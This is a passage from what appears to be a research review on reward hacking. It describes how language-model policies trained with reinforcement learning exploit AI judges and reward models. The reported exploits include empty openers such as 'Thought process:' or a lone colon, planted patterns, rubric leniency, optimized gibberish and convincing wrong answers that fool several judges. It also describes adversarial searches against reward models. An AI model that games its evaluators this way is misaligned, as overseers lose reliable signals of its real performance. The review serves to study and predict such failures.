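An outside measure that is merely noisy causes the opposite problem, making reward models appear to share errors even if they don't. Each random error in the measure makes every reward model look wrong in the same direction on the same output. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside measures with independent errors, since random errors in one will not recur in the other. They recommend measures that work differently, such as an exact check of the answer and a separate AI judge, because two closely related language models may well make the same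 mistakes.

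## Which flaws of an AI judge does reinforcement learning find first?

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy stopped solving problems and wrote only opening phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, an open language model with 72 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct), consistently accepted these phrases as correct, even though it had a reference answer for every question. During the run, the policy's outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence surged.

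Zhao and colleagues then tried ten empty responses, including single punctuation marks, on five sets of questions. The 72B judge accepted "Thought process:" on 67–91% of the questions, depending on the set, and a lone colon on 49–91%. GPT-4o, which researchers often treat as a standard for other judges, accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 54% of school arithmetic questions. A test on ordinary answers would have given little warning of these failures, since the 72B judge agreed closely with human graders on 500 such answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

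A single collapse shows that this can happen, but not how often. It also doesn't explain why the policy converged on opening phrases when the judge also accepted colons and blank spaces. This may be because ordinary solutions often begin with such a phrase, so the policy only had to stop early. If so, the flaw a policy finds first depends on what it already tends to write as well as on the judge's errors.

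### Rewarded outputs per step

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict before training which flaw a policy would exploit first. They used 14 known patterns, such as a lone "{", random characters, a fake system message and the single word "True". For each pattern they measured two rates. The judge's false-positive rate was the share of 471 mathematics problems on which it accepted the pattern as a correct answer. The policy's *propensity* was the share of its outputs that consisted mainly of the pattern, which corresponds to the size of an exploit region. Together with the number of outputs per training step, these give the pattern's *exposure*:

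exposure = outputs per step × propensity × false-positive rate.

A pattern's exposure is the expected number of rewarded outputs with that pattern in each step at the start of training. Lyu and colleagues' policy wrote 256 outputs per step. Suppose it writes one pattern 4% of the time and the judge accepts that pattern 61% of the time. The exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.61, or about 6. If the policy writes another pattern only 0.3% of the time but the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the exposure is about 0.7. The first pattern is rewarded about nine times as often, although it looks less serious when the judge is tested alone.

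A judge's false-positive rate depends on its prompt as well as its model. Zhao and colleagues found that removing the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, cut the 72B judge's average rate on school arithmetic from 88% to zero. With the same change, a 7B model from the same family accepted each empty response at most 22% of the time on every problem set. Lyu and colleagues gave that 7B model a different prompt that also omitted the question, and it accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems. An audit is therefore informative only if it uses the exact prompt the judge will have in training.

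### Planting the patterns

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that almost never wrote any of the 14 patterns, so they first fine-tuned it to produce them. They used 2,000 of the model's own correct answers and replaced some with the patterns, so that each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They made three versions of this starting policy and rotated the shares so that every pattern appeared once at each level. Comparing the three versions under the same judge separates the effect of the policy's habits from the effect of the judge's flaws.

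Each run then lasted 300 steps of GRPO, with the judge's verdict as the only reward and no KL penalty. There were 36 main runs:

- 24 runs combined four judges, hard and easy problems, and the three starting policies.
- 9 runs tested three further judges on hard problems.
- 3 runs used a policy without planted patterns.

A pattern counted as exploited when the rate of wrong outputs that used it and fooled the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 runs. The table shows how well each measure, taken before training, predicted the outcome. The last column gives the chance that the measure ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one, based on the 24 runs with the first four judges.

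| Measure | Runs in which it named the first exploited pattern | Chance of ranking an exploited pattern higher |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 97% |
| False-positive rate | 6 of 12 | 94% |
| Propensity | 2 of 12 | 85% |

In five of the 12 runs, the first pattern the policy exploited had the highest product of false-positive rate and propensity, but not the highest value of either. Ranking patterns by the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help predict exploitation, since it placed exploited patterns higher only 38% of the time. For example, fine-tuning a model into a judge called R1-Distill-Verifier raised its accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers from 93% to 98%, but also raised its acceptance of "{" from 13% to 63%. The policy exploited the fine-tuned judge from all three starting points and the original model from only one of them.

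The last column of the table also shows that the false-positive rate alone identifies the patterns at risk nearly as well as exposure does. The policy can't exploit a pattern that the judge always rejects, however often it writes that pattern. The policy never exploited xVerify, a small model trained specifically to check answers, which accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems. Exposure's advantage is that it better predicts which pattern the policy will exploit first.

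The 12 successes out of 12 are also weaker evidence than they appear, because those runs shared three starting policies. Lyu and colleagues therefore did six more runs, each from its own starting policy. They planted only two patterns, which together made up 3–3.8% of the examples, and chose them so that exposure and one of its two components gave different predictions. In one run, the policy wrote boasts about its "advanced algorithms" 2.1% of the time, and the judge accepted them 61% of the time. It wrote vague claims of proof only 0.6% of the time, but the judge accepted those 90% of the time. The boasts had an exposure of 3.3 and the vague claims 1.4, and the policy exploited the boasts first. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in all six runs, and Lyu and colleagues had recorded every prediction before training.

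### How long exploitation takes

Exploitation began sooner when exposure was higher. In the main runs, it began after roughly 280/exposure steps, which is about 140 steps for a pattern with an exposure of 2 and 70 for one with an exposure of 4. In the six later runs, it began earlier, at 62–73% of the predicted step.

By then, the first exploited patterns in the main runs had each been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. The example of the invented summaries assumed that each rewarded output doubles the exploit's probability, so a handful of rewards would be enough. In these runs, a single reward changed the policy far less. To learn an exploit, the policy therefore has to keep producing it until the rewards add up, rather than produce it just once.

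Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, to simulate a developer noticing it and patching the judge. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy still exploited the same pattern as in the original run. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, and the policy exploited a different one only 10 or 20 steps later than it had exploited the first.

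Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of these four runs. In the other run, it wrongly predicted a fake system message. The judge accepted that message 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the starting policy's outputs, so writing the message raised the acceptance rate by only four percentage points.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All 12 runs with exploitation used hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The policy did not exploit the judge in any of the 12 runs on easy problems, which the original model had solved five to seven times in eight. The judges were no more lenient on the hard problems. Early in training, they accepted 14.7% of the outputs that used the patterns, on hard and easy problems alike.

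What differed was how much each acceptance counted in the GRPO update. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q, every accepted output gets the weight

√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

This version of GRPO divides by seven rather than eight when it calculates the variance, which makes the weights slightly smaller. Early in training, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted roughly 20% of outputs on hard problems, which gives a weight of 1.87, and roughly 64% on easy problems, which gives 0.70. An exploit that succeeds on a hard problem therefore counts more than two and a half times as much as one that succeeds on an easy problem, because few honest answers succeed alongside it.

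The judge sometimes rejects the same pattern, and those rejections push its probability down. If the judge accepts a pattern at rate f, its average weight is proportional to

(f − q)/√(q(1 − q)).

For a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time, this quantity is about 1.0 on the hard problems and −0.06 on the easy ones. Training would slightly discourage the pattern on easy problems, because the policy does better by solving the problem. Weighting propensity by this quantity instead of the false-positive rate raised the 97% in the table to 99%. The quantity also explains why the prediction for the fake system message failed.

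A policy that can earn its reward by doing its task well is thus partly protected from its judge's flaws. The Go adversary lacked this protection. However, the hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, and Lyu and colleagues did not train on hard and easy problems from the same collection, so some of the effect may come from other differences between the problems.

The same formula explains why the first exploit may not last. As an exploit spreads, q rises towards the rate at which the judge accepts it, and only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can still gain. In one run, the policy began to exploit "{" at step 40, and the judge accepted it 69% of the time. At step 50, the policy began to exploit "Thought process:", which the judge accepted 86% of the time and which had replaced "{" by the end. Exposure predicts the start of exploitation, but the final result depends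 more on the judge's false-positive rates, as long as the policy still occasionally writes the pattern that the judge accepts more often.

### The result without planting

Before any planting, Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 outputs from the original model, and only 19 used any of the 14 patterns. Even if the judge had accepted all 19, the combined exposure would have been below 0.03. That is about eight rewards in 300 steps, whereas exploitation took hundreds of rewards.

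Training runs confirmed this. The policy trained for 300 steps against judges that would accept nonsense, and it did not exploit them. The three runs without planted patterns used hard problems and the most vulnerable judge. In a further run against R1-Distill-Verifier, the original model wrote the patterns 5 times in 76,800 outputs.

This negative result matters as much as the successful predictions. The predictions show which flaw comes first when the policy already writes several of the patterns fairly often. Without planting, there would have been nothing to predict. Extending the timing rule to an exposure of 0.03 suggests a wait of roughly 11,000 steps, but that is far outside the range of the data, and training could make the patterns rarer in the meantime.

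Exploits could also enter the training data without being planted, because developers often fine-tune a policy on another model's outputs before reinforcement learning. Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Countdown-Code*, in which exploits in about 1% of such data were enough for the behaviour to return during reinforcement learning. But their own main runs replaced about a quarter of the examples with exploits, and their later runs replaced at least 3%.

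The study also used only one small policy, short runs and mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and it counted exploitation only if it involved one of the 14 patterns. A larger policy might find a flaw that nobody had listed. Zhao and colleagues came across their collapse in an ordinary training experiment, so empty answers can take over without anyone deliberately planting them.

### Planting a flaw in the judge

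Many judges grade an answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria for that question. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) reversed the approach of Lyu and colleagues by planting flaws in the judge and leaving the policy alone. A 27-billion-parameter model graded each answer against its rubric. A second copy of the model added a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had a particular irrelevant feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a specific layout. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, trained on either general instructions or health questions.

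The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations. The table gives the step at which the two scores had clearly separated and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Start of exploitation | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Certain words | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | Step 116 | 1.09 |
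| Instructions | Layout | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common a feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. Self-praise had an odds ratio of 0.53, meaning the odds that a successful answer contained it were about half the odds for an unsuccessful one. Features that were more common in successful answers tended to spread earlier, presumably because training rewarded them along with the good work. Egashira and colleagues saw something similar when an evaluator rewarded particular words in arithmetic answers. Six cases are too few to show that the odds ratio itself determines the timing, and some features may also have been more common from the start.

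Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the policy missed the bonus in the remaining two combinations because it rarely wrote blessings when following instructions or used the required layout in health answers. This explanation fits the idea of exposure, but they did not test it. Three of the six exploits began after step 300, where Lyu and colleagues' runs ended. Steps in the two studies are not equivalent, but a short run without exploitation is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

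Most exploits spread quickly once the policy discovered them, gaining at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The layout was slower, taking about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% of answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. When Wang, Hao and colleagues directly asked the policy for each feature, it produced the layout correctly only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the others. A policy's difficulty in producing a feature can therefore slow an exploit even when the reward for it is large.

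Self-praise was the slowest exploit to appear but did the most harm. On a test of health answers, the original model scored 42.8. Training without any bonus raised the score to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Training with bonuses for certain words or for blessings raised it less, to 44.4 and 43.2 respectively.

### Ordinary leniency

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied reward hacking without planting anything in the policy or the judge. The 7-billion-parameter policy answered medical and science questions, and the judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies served as a reference panel. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited the answer, by the panel's standard, in 10% of its verdicts on medical criteria and 20% on science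 criteria. GPT-OSS-120B did so in about 5% of its verdicts in both subjects.

At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge had started to credit since the previous check. They calculated the share of these criteria, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
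| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rising share alone does not prove exploitation. When a policy stops improving, most of its new credit will be mistaken even if it has learned nothing about its judge. The rewards are better evidence, because GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising steeply while the panel's levelled off. On a separate medical test, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. However, each combination of judge and subject had only one training run, and the panel may share some of the judges' errors.

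Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three ordinary kinds of error. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In another 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on roughly the right topic but did not make the required point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training.

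Here, reinforcement learning made the judge's existing mistakes more and more frequent, rather than singling out one peculiar flaw as it did with the opening phrases. This is probably because a rubric gives partial credit, so the policy can raise its score in small steps, as it can with a reward model, without finding a trick that always wins.

A more accurate judge corrects only part of this, because the rubric may reward the wrong things. After training with GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions, the panel preferred the trained policy's answer on 86% of prompts when it used the rubrics. Without them, it preferred the original model's answer on 78%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much less concise. In a sample of the rubrics, 90% of the weight rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. A judge that applied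 the rubric perfectly would therefore have rewarded the trained policy too.

### A comparison with coding

Studies of coding have examined the same question with flawed tests instead of learned judges. According to a summary by Lyu and colleagues, *CATCH* (2026), a set of coding tasks with deliberate loopholes, showed that exploitation depends on how often the model cheats at the start and how hard the reward is to earn. The same two factors mattered for AI judges.

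*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 runs on programming problems, in which the initial rate of cheating was not enough to predict when exploitation would begin. Some policies that cheated more at the start took longer to reach the point where they cheated in at least half of their outputs. Policies could reach that point sooner if they wrote more programs per problem or trained on easy problems first. Deng and colleagues suggest that an easy-first order leaves the hard problems for late in training, when few correct programs compete with the cheating. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' findings on difficulty.

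One of their loopholes suggests that exposure has limits as a predictor. The policy could see a few example tests and needed to pass only those to earn full reward. Most of the faulty programs that passed were simply incorrect attempts, and relatively few hardcoded the expected outputs, but the hardcoded programs came to dominate training. Measuring exposure separately for each kind of program would have predicted that the incorrect attempts would dominate.

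This is probably because copying the expected outputs works on every problem, whereas each incorrect attempt is wrong in its own way. Yue and Vance had found the same contrast with a grader that made arbitrary errors, since the policy could not carry those errors over to new questions. Lyu and colleagues' experiment could not have revealed this contrast because all 14 of their patterns work on any problem.

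Because of chance, runs with identical settings can also begin exploitation at quite different times. Deng and colleagues built a simulator from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the typical starting point in eight new training setups for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its estimates were off by 11% on average, compared with 24% for estimates based on five real runs of each new setup.

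### Does training "reliably find" a judge's flaws?

The term "adversarial exploiter" fits a policy much better for some flaws than for others. Training reliably amplifies an error that the policy already triggers often, that earns more reward than its other outputs, and that works across many prompts. In Lyu and colleagues' runs with planted patterns and hard problems, exploitation occurred in 12 of the 13 where some pattern had an exposure of at least 1.92. They derived that threshold from their first 24 runs, and it then correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine runs with new judges.

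On present evidence, reinforcement learning does not reliably find flaws that the policy almost never triggers. Policies went whole runs without exploiting judges that accepted a lone bracket, and the policy missed two of the eight bonuses that Wang, Hao and colleagues offered it. Longer runs and more outputs per prompt would make the policy more likely to find such flaws, but nobody has measured by how much.

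Policies exploit the everyday leniency of rubric judges more dependably than the judges' most absurd errors, because they write vague or partly complete answers from the first batch and don't have to discover them. Auditing a judge with strange inputs finds errors that may never matter in training, and it identified the wrong pattern in half of Lyu and colleagues' cases. Predicting what a policy will exploit also requires samples from that policy.

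## What does a deliberate search for reward model errors find that ordinary training does not?

When Lyu and colleagues planted no exploits, their policy did not exploit even very lenient judges, so an evaluator can contain errors that ordinary training doesn't reach. To learn how large these errors are, researchers build searches solely to expose them. Some searches reward an attacker for bad answers that score well, and others start far from sensible text.

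### Two ways of training against the same reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, attacked three reward models from the top of a public ranking. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters as the attacker, which took about as much computing time as ordinary training. The main difference was the reward, which was highest when the reward model under attack gave an answer a high score and a second reward model gave it a low one. When the two disagree like this, at least one is wrong, and a very low second score makes it more likely that the answer is bad.

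For comparison, they trained ordinary policies for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Human annotators then compared pairs of answers, and the table shows how often they preferred the answer that the reward model scored lower.

| Reward model | Overtrained policy | Attacker | Flaw the attacker found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 20% | 100% | High scores for repeating the prompt |
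| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 24% | 83% | High scores for long text with gibberish in the middle |
| Nemotron, 340B | 18% | 79% | High scores for text without punctuation |

The annotators judged only 50 pairs per method, so each figure could be off by 10 points or more, but the gap is far larger. A stricter test counted only answers that the target scored above average and a gold reward model scored near the bottom of the starting policy's range. On new prompts, all of the attacker's answers met both conditions, compared with 1.3% of the overtrained policy's. The overtrained policy's answers were often good, with small quirks such as too much formatting.

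Part of the gap exists because the attacker was rewarded directly for a low score from the second reward model. An ordinary policy gains nothing by making an answer worse, so it tends to keep whatever quality its reward model still rewards. The attacker's success also depended on how its reward weighted the two models. When Bukharin and colleagues weighted them equally, the success rate on the strict test fell from 93% to 16%.

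### Gibberish that outscores good answers

The attacker still wrote mostly readable text, because it began as an ordinary language model. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) removed this limit by using a fixed rule to replace the policy's tokens with others before scoring, so the policy's ordinary text reached the reward model as gibberish. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the policy using only the scores. The main target, an 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama, ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

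The table gives average scores on 100 prompts for that model and for a second one based on Qwen. The two models use different scales, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Text | Llama-based model | Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers by GPT-5 | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Trained gibberish, first replacement rule | +43.78 | +14.81 |
| Trained gibberish, second replacement rule | +33.64 | +16.86 |

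With the first rule, all 800 gibberish responses outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts on the Llama-based reward model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the average difference of 26.3 points would mean that people prefer the gibberish with odds of about 260 billion to one. An optimizer that uses only scores can find this region of extremely high reward.

None of the sequences sampled at random outscored GPT-5's answers on the Llama-based reward model, and only 1% did so on the Qwen-based one. The reward models correctly gave most gibberish low scores, but they overrated particular patterns that took training to discover.

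The policy occasionally succeeded even before training. Its scrambled text averaged −18.15, worse than random tokens, but 9 of 800 responses beat GPT-5's answers. Zhang and colleagues used 512 responses per training step. If the rate was similar on the training prompts, the first step would have included about six successes to learn from, along with hundreds of graded scores showing which scrambled texts were less bad than others.

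An ordinary policy starts with coherent answers. Ordinary gibberish scores far below them, so training would push the policy back long before it reached the patterns that score 40. The policy in the experiment reached those patterns only because the replacement rule put it past the low-scoring gibberish from the start.

Zhang and colleagues also turned off the KL penalty, which would have been a second obstacle. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a gain of 26.3 points would offset at most 263 nats of divergence, or 0.13 nats per token over a 2,048-token response. The high-scoring sequence that Kwa and colleagues found in an older reward model would have added roughly 10 nats per token. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish is repetitive and therefore more predictable, so it would have added fewer nats per token, but a penalty of this size would probably still have ruled it out.

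These results show that a reward model's scores can depart far from quality on responses unlike those in its training comparisons, even when the model ranks first on a benchmark. They provide little evidence about how often ordinary training ends in gibberish.

### Three levels of pressure on process reward models

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution instead of only the finished answer. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested process reward models for mathematical reasoning under three increasing levels of pressure. The Skywork models estimate after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and the last estimate serves as the reward. The Qwen model looks for the first wrong step, so its lowest step score serves as the reward. Both rewards run from 0 to 1.

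The first level involved no optimization. Tiwari and colleagues edited existing solutions and measured how the edits changed the scores given by two 7-billion-parameter models, one from Qwen and one from Skywork. Rephrasing a solution or making it wordier changed the average score by less than 0.05, as it should. Edits that introduced real faults had uneven effects. Inserting a false assumption lowered the Qwen model's score by 0.78 on average but the Skywork model's by only 0.15. Deleting the question lowered the Qwen model's score by just 0.07.

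These edits alone don't show that style no longer sways such models. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) also warns against relying on fixed tests. It reports that learned checkers of mathematical answers are more accurate than rule-based ones on fixed tests but easier to exploit during training.

The second level used gradients to search for up to 100 tokens that would raise the score of flawed solutions. The third used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, with only the process reward. The table compares the smaller Skywork model with the Qwen model.

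| | Skywork, 1.5B | Qwen, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions to new problems, before the search | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| The same solutions with 100 added tokens | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Reward during reinforcement learning | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps |
| Accuracy during reinforcement learning | At most 3–4% | Fell to 0% |

The gradient search failed against the Qwen model, but in ordinary training the policy learned to exploit the model almost immediately. It wrote one empty sentence announcing a step-by-step solution, much like the opening phrases that came to dominate Zhao and colleagues' run. Such a sentence contains no wrong step, so a model that penalizes only wrong steps would not penalize it.

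The search could not have found this exploit because it could only add tokens to a flawed solution, whereas the policy could leave the solution out. A deliberate search can therefore miss errors that training finds. It explores only the changes its designers allow, and a failure may reflect those limits more than the strength of the target. Kwa and colleagues' search had also found little, a sequence that scored 2.2 when ordinary text averaged 0.3, but nobody knows whether a different search would have found much more in the same model.

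A larger Skywork model with 7 billion parameters also held up better against the gradient search. With 50 added tokens, its average score on new problems rose only from 0.32 to 0.39. Tiwari and colleagues did not report a reinforcement learning run against it, so it is unknown whether it would have held up better than the Qwen model in training. The gradient search used only eight solutions to find the tokens and eight to test them.

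### How much of the gain was style?

Against the smaller Skywork model, the policy wrote elaborate solutions that were nearly always wrong. To see what had raised the score, Tiwari and colleagues had another model rephrase these solutions without changing their mathematics. On new problems, the original policy's solutions averaged 0.246 and the trained policy's 0.641. After rephrasing, the trained policy's average dropped to 0.472. The part that disappeared is

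(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 43%

of the gain, which they attribute to style. The same reward model family had barely reacted to the rephrasing of ordinary solutions. Training had found particular wordings that mattered far more than the average test edit suggested.

The other 57%, which Tiwari and colleagues call the content component, remained after rephrasing. Better mathematics can't explain most of it, because accuracy on the training problems never exceeded 4%. Some of it was probably exploitation too, through the structure of the solutions or through claims that sounded right.

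The policy also had little chance of earning reward by solving the problems correctly, because AIME problems are too hard for a model its size. Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on hard problems, so the same reward models might have done better on easier ones.

### Do exploits transfer between evaluators?

The adversary that beat KataGo also won some games against other Go programs. If exploits of reward models transferred in the same way, checking with a second reward model would offer little protection.

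Bukharin and colleagues found that their attacks transferred only weakly for Skywork and not at all between the two Nemotron models. But their method itself made some of this transfer unlikely. When they attacked Skywork and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, they used the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron as the second reward model. The attackers were therefore trained to find answers that the 70B model scored low, so those answers were unlikely to fool it. The failure to transfer from the 70B model to the 340B one is better evidence against transfer, because that attack used a different second reward model.

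Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that a search based on disagreement also misses errors that both reward models share. Afrin and Shihab had proved the same limit for ensembles. The method is therefore least able to find the errors that are most likely to transfer.

Reward models differ a great deal in the replies they score highest and lowest. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked ten open reward models to judge one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, scoring every token in each model's vocabulary as the reply. This search covers every possible one-token reply, but it is feasible only for the shortest answers, because a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 65 billion two-token replies. The rankings differed sharply, even between models from the same developer, but some tendencies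 were common, such as overrating frequent words and giving low scores to the names of some minority groups.

Zhang and colleagues produced separate gibberish for each of their two targets and did not test whether gibberish made for one worked on the other. If the patterns depend on chance details of one network's training, they may well not transfer.

Readable exploits have transferred better, at least between AI judges. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) found short phrases that raised a small judge's score for any text they were attached to. Many also raised scores from larger judges, including GPT-3.5, especially for narrow qualities such as continuity. They worked less well when the larger judges scored overall quality, and their success on a second set of texts was mixed.

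### Answers that are wrong but convincing

The clearest case of transfer is a policy that learned to write convincing wrong answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answer school arithmetic questions and judge its own answers without a reference answer. Zhou then trained the model to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The answer format discouraged reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

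Other judges then graded the same answers. The table shows how many of the wrong ones each accepted in one of three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen, 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma, 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama, 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen 4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 44% | 55% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers, although the increase for Llama was small. All of these judges were already lenient, which accounts for much of the apparent transfer. The effect was larger when Zhou required judges from all three model families to accept an answer during training. The three then unanimously accepted 73% of the policy's wrong answers, up from 41%, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was not used in training, accepted 85%, up from 56%.

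Zhou's explanation is that judges that have no reference answer grade how plausible a response looks, and the same responses look plausible to all of them. The judge could solve 93% of the questions itself, so the errors did not come from an inability to do the arithmetic. In a smaller test, Zhou made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the one given, and it accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers.

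This kind of exploitation appeared in only three of five runs with a Gemma model as both policy and judge. It also requires wrong answers, because the gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When the Qwen policy could reason before answering, its starting accuracy was 84% and the gap was only about 9 percentage points.

### Which errors matter for training?

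The gibberish earned far more undeserved reward than any of these arithmetic answers, but it is less dangerous in practice. A policy that starts from sensible text is unlikely to reach it, and a developer who reads a single output will notice it. The empty sentence that defeated the process reward model is also easy to spot.

Convincing wrong answers are easier to reach and harder to notice. Those in Zhou's paper were slightly shorter after training and had no odd formatting, and only the arithmetic showed they were wrong. Checking the arithmetic requires a reference answer or someone willing to redo the calculation, and many tasks that depend on learned evaluators have no reference answer.

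People may not notice optimized text either. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained to write instructions that make another model's answers score higher with a judge. Three judges that weren't used in the training also gave these answers the highest scores. Human evaluators missed an older attack only 4% of the time, but they flagged the new answers only slightly more often than ordinary ones. Some of the new answers may really have been better, however.

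The gibberish would matter more if a policy were itself looking for its evaluator's errors, or if its training data already contained such text, because either would give the policy the starting point that Zhang and colleagues had to build. For a policy that starts with sensible text and learns only from its scores, the errors that deserve the most attention are those that a second evaluator, and perhaps a human reader, would also miss.

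## Must a policy be more capable than its evaluator to exploit it?

The Go results suggest that a policy can exploit an evaluator more capable than itself, since the adversary that beat KataGo lost to amateurs. Training every policy against a stronger model may therefore not prevent exploitation. Capability may still affect which errors a policy can exploit, because a convincing wrong answer is harder to write than a lone colon, which some AI judges have accepted as correct.

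### Three meanings of "more capable"

A policy can exploit its evaluator without having more parameters or being better at the task. It only needs to have become more likely to produce outputs that the evaluator overrates. The Go adversary, for example, was much worse than KataGo at Go, but training had fitted it closely to KataGo's mistakes.

A policy can learn a judge's weaknesses from repeated scoring. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of ordinary wrong answers but 60% of wrong answers that open with a certain phrase. After ten answers of each kind, the expected difference in acceptance rates is 40 percentage points, twice its standard error of √((0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4)/10) = 0.2, or 20 points. The policy can learn to use the phrase without solving the problem or understanding why the phrase works.

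In one test, Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted every answer written outside the box meant for the final answer. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters that received only verdicts from the judge began to exploit this flaw at step 150, after about 300 accepted outputs.

### Policies of two sizes

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of policy size by optimizing policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, although they had thought the larger one might overoptimize substantially faster. The gap between proxy and gold reward, which they treat as a sign of how far a policy has exploited its reward model, was also almost the same. The 6B policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. It also moved more slowly, reaching a lower KL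 divergence after the same number of training steps.

Both policies were at least 100 times larger than that reward model, so this comparison can't show what happens when the policy is smaller. But Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, which was larger than one policy and smaller than the other, and saw similar results. Which model was larger seems to have made little difference.

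They offer one possible explanation. In Lambert's formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, policy size matters only through the starting probabilities. Both policies learned these from the same human demonstrations, so the larger one may differ only in imitating them more accurately. Under this explanation, the result would not hold if the larger policy already wrote exploits that the smaller one never produced.

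Gao and colleagues describe this part of their work as brief, and comparing only two policy sizes, a factor of five apart, could easily miss a trend. They also considered both policies too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Their synthetic gold standard leaves out cases where people choose an output that only appears to be what they want, and a more capable policy might do the most damage in those cases.

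Rafailov and colleagues tested direct alignment methods at three model sizes, and the smallest models overoptimized soonest. But in those methods the policy also provides the implied scores, so a smaller policy is a weaker evaluator too.

### Small policies against large judges

More recent experiments have paired small policies with much larger evaluators. The table gives their parameter counts, where known. It leaves out the 27-billion-parameter judge that Wang, Hao and colleagues used, because they had planted its flaws.

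| Policy | Evaluator | Did the policy exploit it? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | xVerify, 0.5B | No | Lyu and colleagues |
| 1.5B | Qwen process reward model, 7B | Yes, within 100 steps | Tiwari and colleagues |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 judge, 7B | Yes, with planted patterns | Lyu and colleagues |
| 1.5B | Qwen3.6 judge, 35B | Very probably, with planted patterns | Lyu and colleagues |
| 4B | The same Qwen model, 4B | Yes | Zhou |
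| 7B | Qwen2.5 judge, 72B | Yes, until it stopped solving problems | Zhao and colleagues |
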